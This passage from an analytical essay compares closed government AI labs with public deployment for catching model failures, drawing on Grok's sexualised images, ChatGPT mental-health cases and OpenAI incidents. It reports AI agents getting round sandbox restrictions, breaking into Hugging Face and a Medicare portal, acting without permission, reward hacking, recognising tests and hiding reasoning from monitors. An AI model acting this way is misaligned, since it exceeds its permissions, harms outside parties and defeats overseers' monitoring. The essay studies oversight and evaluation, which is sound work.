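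The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, looked at a slightly longer period and counted sexualised images of men and children as well. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 to be sexualised. The same share of all 4.6 million images from the period is about 3 million.

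Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that 23,000 sexualised images were of children. This implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. It isn't possible to tell from either organisation's total how many of the images were illegal, because a sexualised image isn't necessarily illegal.

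Even so, this is a well-documented case of apparently criminal misuse of a public model. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes sexual images of children as the most clearly illegal kind of content. Each day of delay added about 2,100 such images, according to CCDH's figures.

The company learned very little from mass use here that it couldn't have learned beforehand. A single tester who asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph would probably have found the problem within minutes. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and notes that X never mentioned Grok in its risk reports to the European Union and rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. She believes the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, much of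 what Grok did hardly counts as a failure, because its developer had accepted the danger.

Users' posts were public, so outsiders noticed at once. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by late January. The regulators moved much more slowly than the company. As of October 2026, Ofcom, the British media regulator, had finished gathering evidence about X but had not yet decided whether the company broke the law. The Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom also couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. But the company restricted the app after Ofcom approached it.

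The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, by which time an EU ban on "nudification" tools was taking effect. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). It could discourage another company from releasing a similar feature, but it came eleven months after the pictures.

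### Whether users agreed to be test subjects

Critics object that mass deployment amounts to experimenting on people without their consent. Patients in a drug trial learn what the trial is for and can refuse to take part. The 981 people in the study by OpenAI and MIT knew they were joining a study. Someone who opens a chatbot for help with homework hasn't given comparable consent, even though the company expects to learn from whatever goes wrong.

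People don't usually understand a product's terms of service as an agreement to join an experiment, though a company might argue that accepting them amounts to consent. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that under its terms, users may not seek advice about self-harm and should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. But a 16-year-old in crisis is poorly placed to consent to an experiment. If the states are right that OpenAI exaggerated its products' safety, many adults also accepted a risk without knowing its size. Some victims, such as the women and children in Grok's pictures, never used the product and so never accepted any terms.

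Defenders of release can point instead to its benefits. Users choose these products, presumably because they find them useful, and OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can support people in distress and guide them towards relatives or professionals. A chatbot that did this well could prevent more deaths than it contributed to. OpenAI's estimates don't show whether ChatGPT does, because they count the people in distress and not what happened to them afterwards. An overall benefit would be a good reason to keep offering the product, but a weaker reason to test each new version on everybody at once, since users could get most of the benefit from the previous version while a smaller group tried the new one.

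Another defence is that people would have suffered the same harm from another model. This is sometimes true, and then the release is responsible only for the difference in harm between the two models. A distressed person who can't use one chatbot may well open another, which might answer better or worse. Software for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok offered it, but Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes how Grok brought this abuse from obscure websites to a mainstream platform, where people used it thousands of times an hour at the peak. Many of them would probably not have looked for a specialist tool, so most of the harm seems to have been additional.

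The defence closest to iterative deployment is that repairs protect later users. In the worked example, a repair prevents 1,000 failures a week, or 52,000 a year, after a full release that caused 4,100. But the company would also have prevented those 52,000 failures by keeping the model private, since its own release began the harm. The repair is a real gain only if people would otherwise have used a model with the same fault, or if the lesson carries over to later models that the company would have released anyway. OpenAI's new mental health tests may well meet that condition, whereas Grok's restrictions mostly ended a harm that the feature had created.

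The consent objection is therefore very strong when a few paid testers could have found the failure, as with Grok. It is weaker when a failure appears only in long, private conversations that are hard to simulate, and when the public already uses similar products. Even then, a company could start with adult volunteers, like those in OpenAI's promised alpha phase. They would give real consent and, going by the arithmetic, their better reporting would probably make up for much of their smaller number. But they could not consent for children or for people whom users target.

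### Which harms a closed lab would avoid

A closed lab would avoid nearly all the direct harm its own model could do to the public. Children couldn't talk to it at night, and nobody could use it to post altered photographs of strangers. Criminals would have to steal the model or recruit someone inside the lab to use it. These protections matter most if the lab's model can do dangerous things that no public model can, because people then have no substitute.

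For more ordinary harms, much depends on whether commercial companies continue to serve the public. If they do, people who might have used the government's model will use theirs, and a suicidal teenager will be no safer. The harm will occur on the companies' products, so it won't appear in the lab's record. If the lab's model would have answered such people better, keeping it secret leaves them somewhat worse off, unless the lab shares its tests and repairs with the companies.

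If the government instead shut down the commercial products, it would prevent more of this harm, but people would lose the products' benefits. Some would turn to foreign services or to models they could download and run themselves, and no developer can withdraw a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

The lab's staff would still be exposed to the model's failures. If 10,000 of them resembled ChatGPT's users, each week about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with the model, and about 7 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The true numbers would probably be lower, because people are less likely to confide in a work tool that their employer monitors. Confiding less would protect some of them from bad answers, but it could also keep the lab from noticing that the model gives such answers.

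## What a closed lab's own users would find, and what they would miss

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what a closed lab's staff would notice. Several of the company's most serious problems that year involved models that only its own employees used or tested. OpenAI caught some of these problems quickly but learned of others late, in one case after the victim had gone public.

### Failures that staff and testers caught

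Only a limited group of OpenAI staff was using the unreleased model that got around its sandbox. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

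In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models and had been told to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instead, getting past OpenAI's restrictions to post there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This did little harm, but the same mistake at a classified lab would have leaked secret research.

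OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Over a long session, each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. The monitor that OpenAI added before restoring access therefore evaluates whole sessions. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions to staff.

OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode does support giving people access in small steps, but those people can be a lab's own staff. OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't estimate p. Presumably p was fairly high if a limited group encountered several examples.

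A lab's own users may also want to keep a faulty model running. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who called the model "well loved" and said that taking it offline had slowed the company's own work. OpenAI paused it anyway. Zvi also complains that the older monitoring caught the incidents only after they happened, and that OpenAI didn't explain why.

Tests worked better for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT in October 2026. The company shelved it on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was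 also better than its predecessor at completing difficult work alone. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and stopping it from giving up too easily.

A closed lab could have found both faults the same way, since OpenAI found them before the public had used the model. It would have more trouble reproducing OpenAI's decision to shelve the release. Jain said the company's bar is particularly high when it releases models to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A closed lab never releases a model, so it would have to set another point at which models must meet a high standard. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using a model. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

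### Failures that OpenAI learned of late

The best-known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, could hack. Some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) says it had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

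Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and that the company reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face published this on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an alert notified the company of unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its role on 21 July.

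On 20 July OpenAI also published its account of the long-running model and the better monitoring built for that model. This monitoring was among the safeguards OpenAI had left off during the hacking test. So the company had learned from one group of users that its models would work around restrictions, but hadn't applied the lesson to a test where the same behaviour was more dangerous.

There were also earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security investigation in early July, and it acknowledges that the people leading the investigation didn't recognize the significance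 of what the first team had seen.

In this case, p was high and several employees noticed something, but r was still close to zero for weeks because nobody who understood the danger had all the information. More public users wouldn't have helped, since the public had no access to the main model involved. An outsider discovered the attack only because it was the target. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's statement that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openness, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his staff had contained the attack before OpenAI contacted them.

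OpenAI took much longer to notice an intrusion in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity, and told the responsible agency on 10 September.

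Of those 83 days, about 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the intrusion and another 29 before it told the agency. It sent the warning to an email address meant for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He has a point, but his own office didn't hear until nine days after the email arrived, which suggests that a state-run lab wouldn't necessarily pass warnings upwards any faster.

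The retrospective review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, whereas the worked example counted only the times that staff used the model. At a million uses a week, a closed lab's staff would take about 19 years to reach one billion, but its agents could produce billions of runs in training and testing alone. For a failure that depends on the model and the task rather than the user, a closed lab may therefore have as large an n as a company with a huge number of public users. Its difficulty would be r, as it was for OpenAI, which had the logs of the Medicare intrusion from the day it happened but apparently didn't recognise it until it went back and searched them.

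### Who would use a government lab's model

A closed lab can run agents without public users, but the agents can't show how a lonely teenager or a confused pensioner would respond to the model. Whether the lab can learn that depends on who its own users are.

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff. It launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Its users are a good guide to who would use the models of a government-service lab, where officials outside the lab also get access, although GenAI.mil isn't itself a closed lab because its models are commercial.

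GenAI.mil, the War Department's AI service, has many users. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel used the service in its first nine months. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that figure from an official's claim a few weeks later. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of especially active users at about 500,000. The weekly figure is higher than the earlier nine-month total, so either the new chatbots attracted many people very quickly or the department changed how it counted users.

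Two million users are 200 times as many as in the worked example's closed lab, but only about one 600th of ChatGPT's weekly users. If each of them used the model 100 times a week, as the lab's staff do in the example, a failure with p of one in 100 million would happen twice a week. The first report would take 50 weeks on average at r = 0.01 and five weeks at r = 0.1, compared with ten weeks for the public company in the example. Most people probably use the service much less, and at ten uses a week each, the first report would take ten times as long.

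A government-service lab that was good at collecting reports might do almost as well as a public product at finding rare failures that affect everyone equally, but it would do much worse at finding failures that depend on the user. I know of no published comparison between GenAI.mil's users and the public, but some differences follow from what the department is.

The department employs no children, apart from some 17-year-old recruits, and few very old people. Nearly everyone works in English, so users would seldom discover that a safeguard fails in Arabic or Swahili. Military linguists might notice, and they would be unusually good at explaining what was wrong. The department says ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. People doing that work are less likely to ask about a failing marriage, and personal conversations are where Anthropic's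 researchers found the most potential for harm to people's judgment.

The department's users would still include vulnerable people. If they resembled ChatGPT's users, OpenAI's estimates imply that 3,000 of the 2 million would show signs of suicidal planning each week, and 1,400 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if only a hundredth as many said such things to a work tool, the lab would see about 30 and 14 cases a week, enough to learn something about how its model responds. On the same assumptions, a cleared-staff lab with ten thousand users would see about eight and four a year, and its security vetting would probably lower these numbers.

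Deliberate misuse would be rarer than among the public. Government employees log in under their own names and can lose their jobs or go to prison, so few would try a jailbreak for fun. This is good for safety, but it would make the lab's safeguards look stronger than they are. A lab that sees almost no successful jailbreaks can't tell whether its model resists them or its users don't attempt them. An insider who wanted to misuse the model, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government, would also have strong reasons to hide it.

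Commercial users choose to use a chatbot, but the department's leaders have pushed their staff to use one. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told every member of the department to make AI part of their work every day (The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*). This pressure could help uncover failures, because it brings in reluctant users who may spot faults that enthusiasts forgive. But an officer whose superiors want everyone to adopt AI may hesitate to report its failures.

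The department's staff can also ask three chatbots the same question. When the answers disagree, even someone who doesn't know the subject can see that at least one is wrong, which should raise r for hallucinations. A government lab that replaced the commercial models with a single one of its own would lose this check.

### What secrecy does to a warning

Classified projects commonly divide their work into compartments, so that people learn only what they need for their own part. This limits what a spy can steal, but it also restricts what employees can report when they notice a failure. The engineer who could fix the model may not be allowed to know what the user was working on.

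Suppose, as before, that a lab takes a problem seriously only after the third report. In the worked example, the closed lab receives 0.9 reports a week of a failure with p of one in a million, so the third arrives after a little over three weeks on average. If the lab is divided into ten equal compartments that don't share reports, each receives 0.09 a week, and the first compartment to reach three takes about 11 weeks on average. The lab as a whole would typically have had nine or ten reports by then, but until that point no compartment would have seen more than two, which could seem like flukes.

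A failure could also appear in only one compartment, for example if only its staff use the model to interpret satellite images. If nothing about their conversations can leave the compartment, developers outside it can't learn of the failure from these users, so the developers' r for it is zero. The lab could give a small team access to every compartment and use software to search all the logs. But that team would be a very valuable target for spies, so security officers would probably resist the idea or keep the team tiny.

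A warning went astray at OpenAI between May and July without formal compartments to block it. A large organisation can lose information because the people who have it don't realise that others need it. Secrecy rules would make this more likely and would also exclude some of the outsiders who might later point out the failure.

Outsiders put pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a media event. The company promised a technical report and published it five weeks after admitting its role. It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve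 documents. In Australia, the emails about Medicare became public because a senator requested them.

Much of this pressure affected what OpenAI disclosed rather than what it discovered, since its own staff traced the attack and ran the search that found the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI might have published a full report without anyone demanding one. But public scrutiny gave the company a strong reason to look for similar incidents and make the repairs it had promised. Without that scrutiny, managers at a secret lab would have to provide the motivation themselves.

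The lab might also be unable to admit what had happened. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If the agent had belonged to a classified project, an admission would have revealed that the project existed and roughly what its models could do. Without one, Hugging Face might have kept searching for a criminal, and the lab would have gone without the help Hugging Face gave OpenAI in working out what the agents did. The Australian papers show a milder reluctance to disclose among government staff, who worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

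### Who decides whether a warning matters

A warning that reaches the people at the top may still achieve little if they don't want to believe it. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, thinks this is the most dangerous part of developing AI in secret. He expects a few dozen people to check whether the latest AI can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss and which repairs aren't worth making. He thinks these leaders would be inclined to conclude that they hadn't been taking huge risks.

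He compares this to the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded it was safe. He predicts equally serious arguments in a secret AI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy keeps out the wrong people. Manhattan Project officials worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies found out about it. He expects that with AI, too, rival governments would know roughly what was going on while independent scientists and most legislators would not. A president who already supported the AI project might also see an employee who spoke out as a traitor.

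A small group makes the final decision at commercial companies too, as it did with the sycophantic update, but the public can object afterwards. But Kokotajlo mainly has in mind a company that works with the White House, and a formal government programme might have stronger rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would address some of his concerns. Several American agencies have dissent channels, through which staff can object to a policy. Some only ensure that leaders hear the objection. She wants a channel that requires objections to be resolved, modeled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When an employee there disputes a safety decision, a panel of three reviews the case. The panelists ideally have relevant expertise and are outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal if the panel's answer seems inadequate.

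The main weakness of existing channels is fear of retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this fear has often kept people from using them, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. She proposes letting a surrogate argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. This would work better in a large department than in a compartment of twelve people, where colleagues could easily guess who had complained. The panel's members would also need clearance for the compartment, which might leave few people who were both qualified and independent.

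Hastings-Woodhouse writes that it is "untested" whether protections for government whistleblowers cover people who use dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but experts disagree so much about AI risk that an employee could struggle to prove one. She suggests that Congress explicitly protect dissent channels and consider covering anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

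She would also let even junior technical staff stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt production. The person who stopped the run might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, with a board making the final decision. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but requiring approval for longer pauses should limit the damage.

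These measures would help most when somebody understands a danger but can't get others to act. The testers who disliked the sycophantic update might have used a dissent channel, and a panel could have delayed the launch. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's on-call staff in June could evidently have stopped the test but didn't think they needed to, so a cord would not have helped. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, as well as to the project's leaders. That might have helped more, because one of those teams might have connected the observations from May with the alert in June.

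### What a closed lab could do better

A closed lab would have some advantages over a company, such as being able to keep a record of every conversation and everything its agents did. If the lab later discovered a new kind of failure, it could search that record for earlier cases. OpenAI's retrospective review, for example, revealed an intrusion that apparently nobody at the company had noticed, but weeks too late to prevent it.

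The lab could train its users to recognise failures and make reporting them part of their job. The Pentagon already offers free training on each of GenAI.mil's chatbots, although learning to use a tool may not teach people how it fails. If the lab's staff rated answers as rarely as Google's developers did, a million uses a week would produce about 6,000 ratings. If each of the ten thousand staff instead had to assess ten answers a week and explain any problem, the lab would get 100,000 assessments a week, most of them more informative than a thumbs-down. Some people would fill in the form carelessly, so the lab would need to check a sample.

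A closed government lab would also not face the commercial pressure behind the sycophantic update. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single government project could set one standard for when to pause, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it.

Other pressures would replace the commercial ones. She warns that a government project may tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken by an adversary, and Hegseth tells his staff that mastering AI will let them "outpace our adversaries". Commercial pressure doesn't always lead a company to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before a conference at which it has often launched products. A general who believed China was a month behind might not find it easier to hold a model back than OpenAI did.

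Hastings-Woodhouse recommends checkpoints during each model's development where such a decision would be made. The technical teams would have to make a safety case to the board, and win the agreement of a supermajority, before staff could use the model and again before it gained access to new systems or data. These checkpoints could replace the scrutiny a company applies before a public release. For agents, they also come at a better time, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. But the board would still judge the model on evidence from the lab's own tests and users.

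### Losses under each arrangement

A cleared-staff lab would lose the most if no commercial companies were serving the public with comparable models:

- Nearly all failures that affect only children, people who don't use English, or people in acute distress.
- Most faults that occur less than about once in 100 million uses. Failures of agents that work alone are an exception, because the lab can run them billions of times.
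- The jailbreaks that members of the public invent and share.
- False statements about places and subjects that none of its staff happen to know.
- Early signs that people have started using AI for something new, as when ChatGPT's users turned to it for personal advice.
- Journalists, customers and courts that can make managers deal with a known problem. Victims outside the lab might still notice an attack, but they might never learn where it came from.

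A government-service lab would recover part of this through its larger and more varied workforce. It would still lose:

- Failures that affect children, and most of those that appear only in other languages.
- Much of what people tell a chatbot in private. With 2 million users, a few dozen might still reveal serious distress each week.
- Most deliberate misuse, because its users are identifiable and have a lot to lose.
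- Some rare failures, depending on how often people use the model and how many problems they report. At 100 uses a week each and r = 0.1, this loss could be close to zero for faults that affect all users equally.
- Part of the outside pressure. It would be hard to keep millions of employees from talking about a chatbot they use every day, but they couldn't freely publish their conversations with it.

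Either kind of lab could work alongside commercial companies and learn from the failures of their models. It could collect public jailbreaks, read about lawsuits and copy the companies' tests. Its remaining losses would be:

- Failures peculiar to its own model, which no commercial user can encounter.
- Anything the companies notice and keep to themselves, unless the government requires them to share it. Australia waited at least 29 days for news that OpenAI already had.
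- Outside pressure to repair the lab's own model, since a newspaper that exposes a fault in ChatGPT gives the lab a useful warning but doesn't oblige it to check for the same fault.

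## Replaying recorded use and forecasting rare failures

A lab with no public users can still test a new model on messages from the public if it has a record of real conversations. The model answers the same messages, and nobody outside the lab sees its replies. OpenAI now replays conversations this way before its releases. After release, it can also check how well the replays predicted the models' behaviour.

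### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper that OpenAI published in June 2026, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In each one, pick a message from the user and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
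3. Have AI auditors search the new replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then have a grader (another model with fixed instructions) count how often each kind occurs. These counts are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

A bad reply in a replay harms nobody, because no user receives it. By contrast, the AI judges that search ChatGPT's logs for worsening moods find a failure only after a user has suffered it.

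The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned what the model wrote, such as hateful text or support for a user's delusions, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about having used a tool.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The team had not yet looked at the real rates, so the final forecasts were blind, though not made entirely in advance.

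### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of hard test prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They covered nine of the 20 kinds of failure. Across the three new releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine failures rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

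Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed on any of the hard prompts on that subject, so those prompts couldn't show a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. A developer can accept this, since small changes rarely affect a decision to release.

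Predicting the rates was harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly a factor of 10 or more.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but it was no more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

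The simulation predicted one of GPT-5.4's failure rates closely but greatly underestimated another. GPT-5.4 lied about tools 207 times per 100,000 replies, up from 65 with GPT-5.2, and the simulation had predicted 198. It also presented claims it knew to be false as facts 322 times per 100,000 replies, when the simulation had predicted 127. The old rate of 268 would have been a much better guess.

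For a company with many public users, then, the simulation mostly helps by warning of big changes, which assuming no change can never do. A closed lab would depend on it more because it has no earlier public rate to use as a forecast. Even from a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two or three, the lab would learn something new about how its model would behave with the public.

### Calculator hacking

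During training, GPT-5.1 learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means learning behaviour that training rewards but the developer didn't want. A user would have seen what looked like a search followed by an answer, and would probably have had no reason to complain.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations from the releases it studied. OpenAI later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking there, so the audit would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but a single case of a fairly common behaviour is little evidence of whether the audit would find a rare one.

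The simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected a steep drop when the rate was about to triple.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages were exactly right, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error for any kind of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5.

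The researchers suspect the main problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Their explanation is plausible because the failure depends on how the model uses its browser, but they haven't yet shown that their forecasts have improved.

OpenAI learned of the 21-fold error by counting calculator hacking in real conversations after the release. A closed lab could check forecasts about its staff's conversations the same way, but it could never check a forecast about the public. To decide how far to trust such forecasts, it would have to rely on the experience of other developers, whose models may differ from its own.

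### Whether the model can tell it is a test

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer than it is. This is a bigger problem for a closed lab than for a company, because the lab would have to learn from tests much of what a company learns from the public.

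Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests. The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file with a particular name. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

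A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one otherwise, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In tests designed to elicit scheming against a model's developers, 27% of GPT-5.2's samples included reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

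Replayed conversations therefore seem to solve much of this problem for ordinary failures. They help less with failures that a model conceals, because ordinary conversations seldom give it a good opportunity to misbehave. To learn what its model would do with such an opportunity, a lab has to construct one, and the constructed scenario may again contain clues that it is a test.

The graders also need the model's reasoning to be honest, because they read the chain of thought to judge, for example, whether the model knew that a statement was false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If this trend continues, graders might report fewer failures because there is less evidence of them, even if failures are just as common.

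### Replaying the lab's own work

The easiest usage records for a closed lab to obtain are its own. Williams and colleagues tested replaying such records before OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-5.5. They took about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed them with the new model.

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot. In one session it may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times, and each step depends on the result of the last. The lab can't let an untested agent do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage the lab is trying to predict. OpenAI's solution was to have another language model simulate the tools by making up a realistic response to each command the agent gives.

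The simulated responses were unconvincing at first. Given one real session and one simulated session, a judge model mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only network access. The simulated session then passed as real 49.5% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was powered by GPT-5.4, and a more capable agent might still be able to tell the difference.

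When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the original sessions. The replays with GPT-5.5 showed more misbehaviour than those with GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI knew this before its staff got the new model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

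A closed lab could copy all of this, although it might have to run the replays separately in each compartment if it is divided into them. But replays of staff sessions can't show how the model would answer a frightened 15-year-old.

### Public conversations as a substitute

To replay recorded use, the lab needs other people's conversations. The best-known public collection is WildChat, which has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and explicitly agreed to the publication of their anonymised transcripts.

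Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting failure rates with the models' actual failure rates. The estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 64% of the time.

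That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. A closed lab could get it at almost no cost and without telling anyone, since it can download the transcripts and replay them on its own computers. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate ChatGPT's users had encountered it. The behavior didn't exist when WildChat's users had their conversations, so old conversations can expose a new failure as long as people still ask for the same sort of thing.

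A lab could also use WildChat to compare its model with commercial ones. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This might mean that both methods detect serious misalignment, or that both mainly reflect how good a model is in general. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although an older judge model gave almost the same order.

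WildChat has gaps. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. People who know that strangers will read their conversations probably leave out their most serious problems. A collection from 2023 also contains almost nothing from people using agents. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest.

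### Why old conversations lose value

People change what they ask for as models improve, so old conversations can stop representing current use. A lab that replayed conversations from early 2024, for example, would have seen too few of the requests for personal advice that had become common on ChatGPT a year later, even if its graders worked well.

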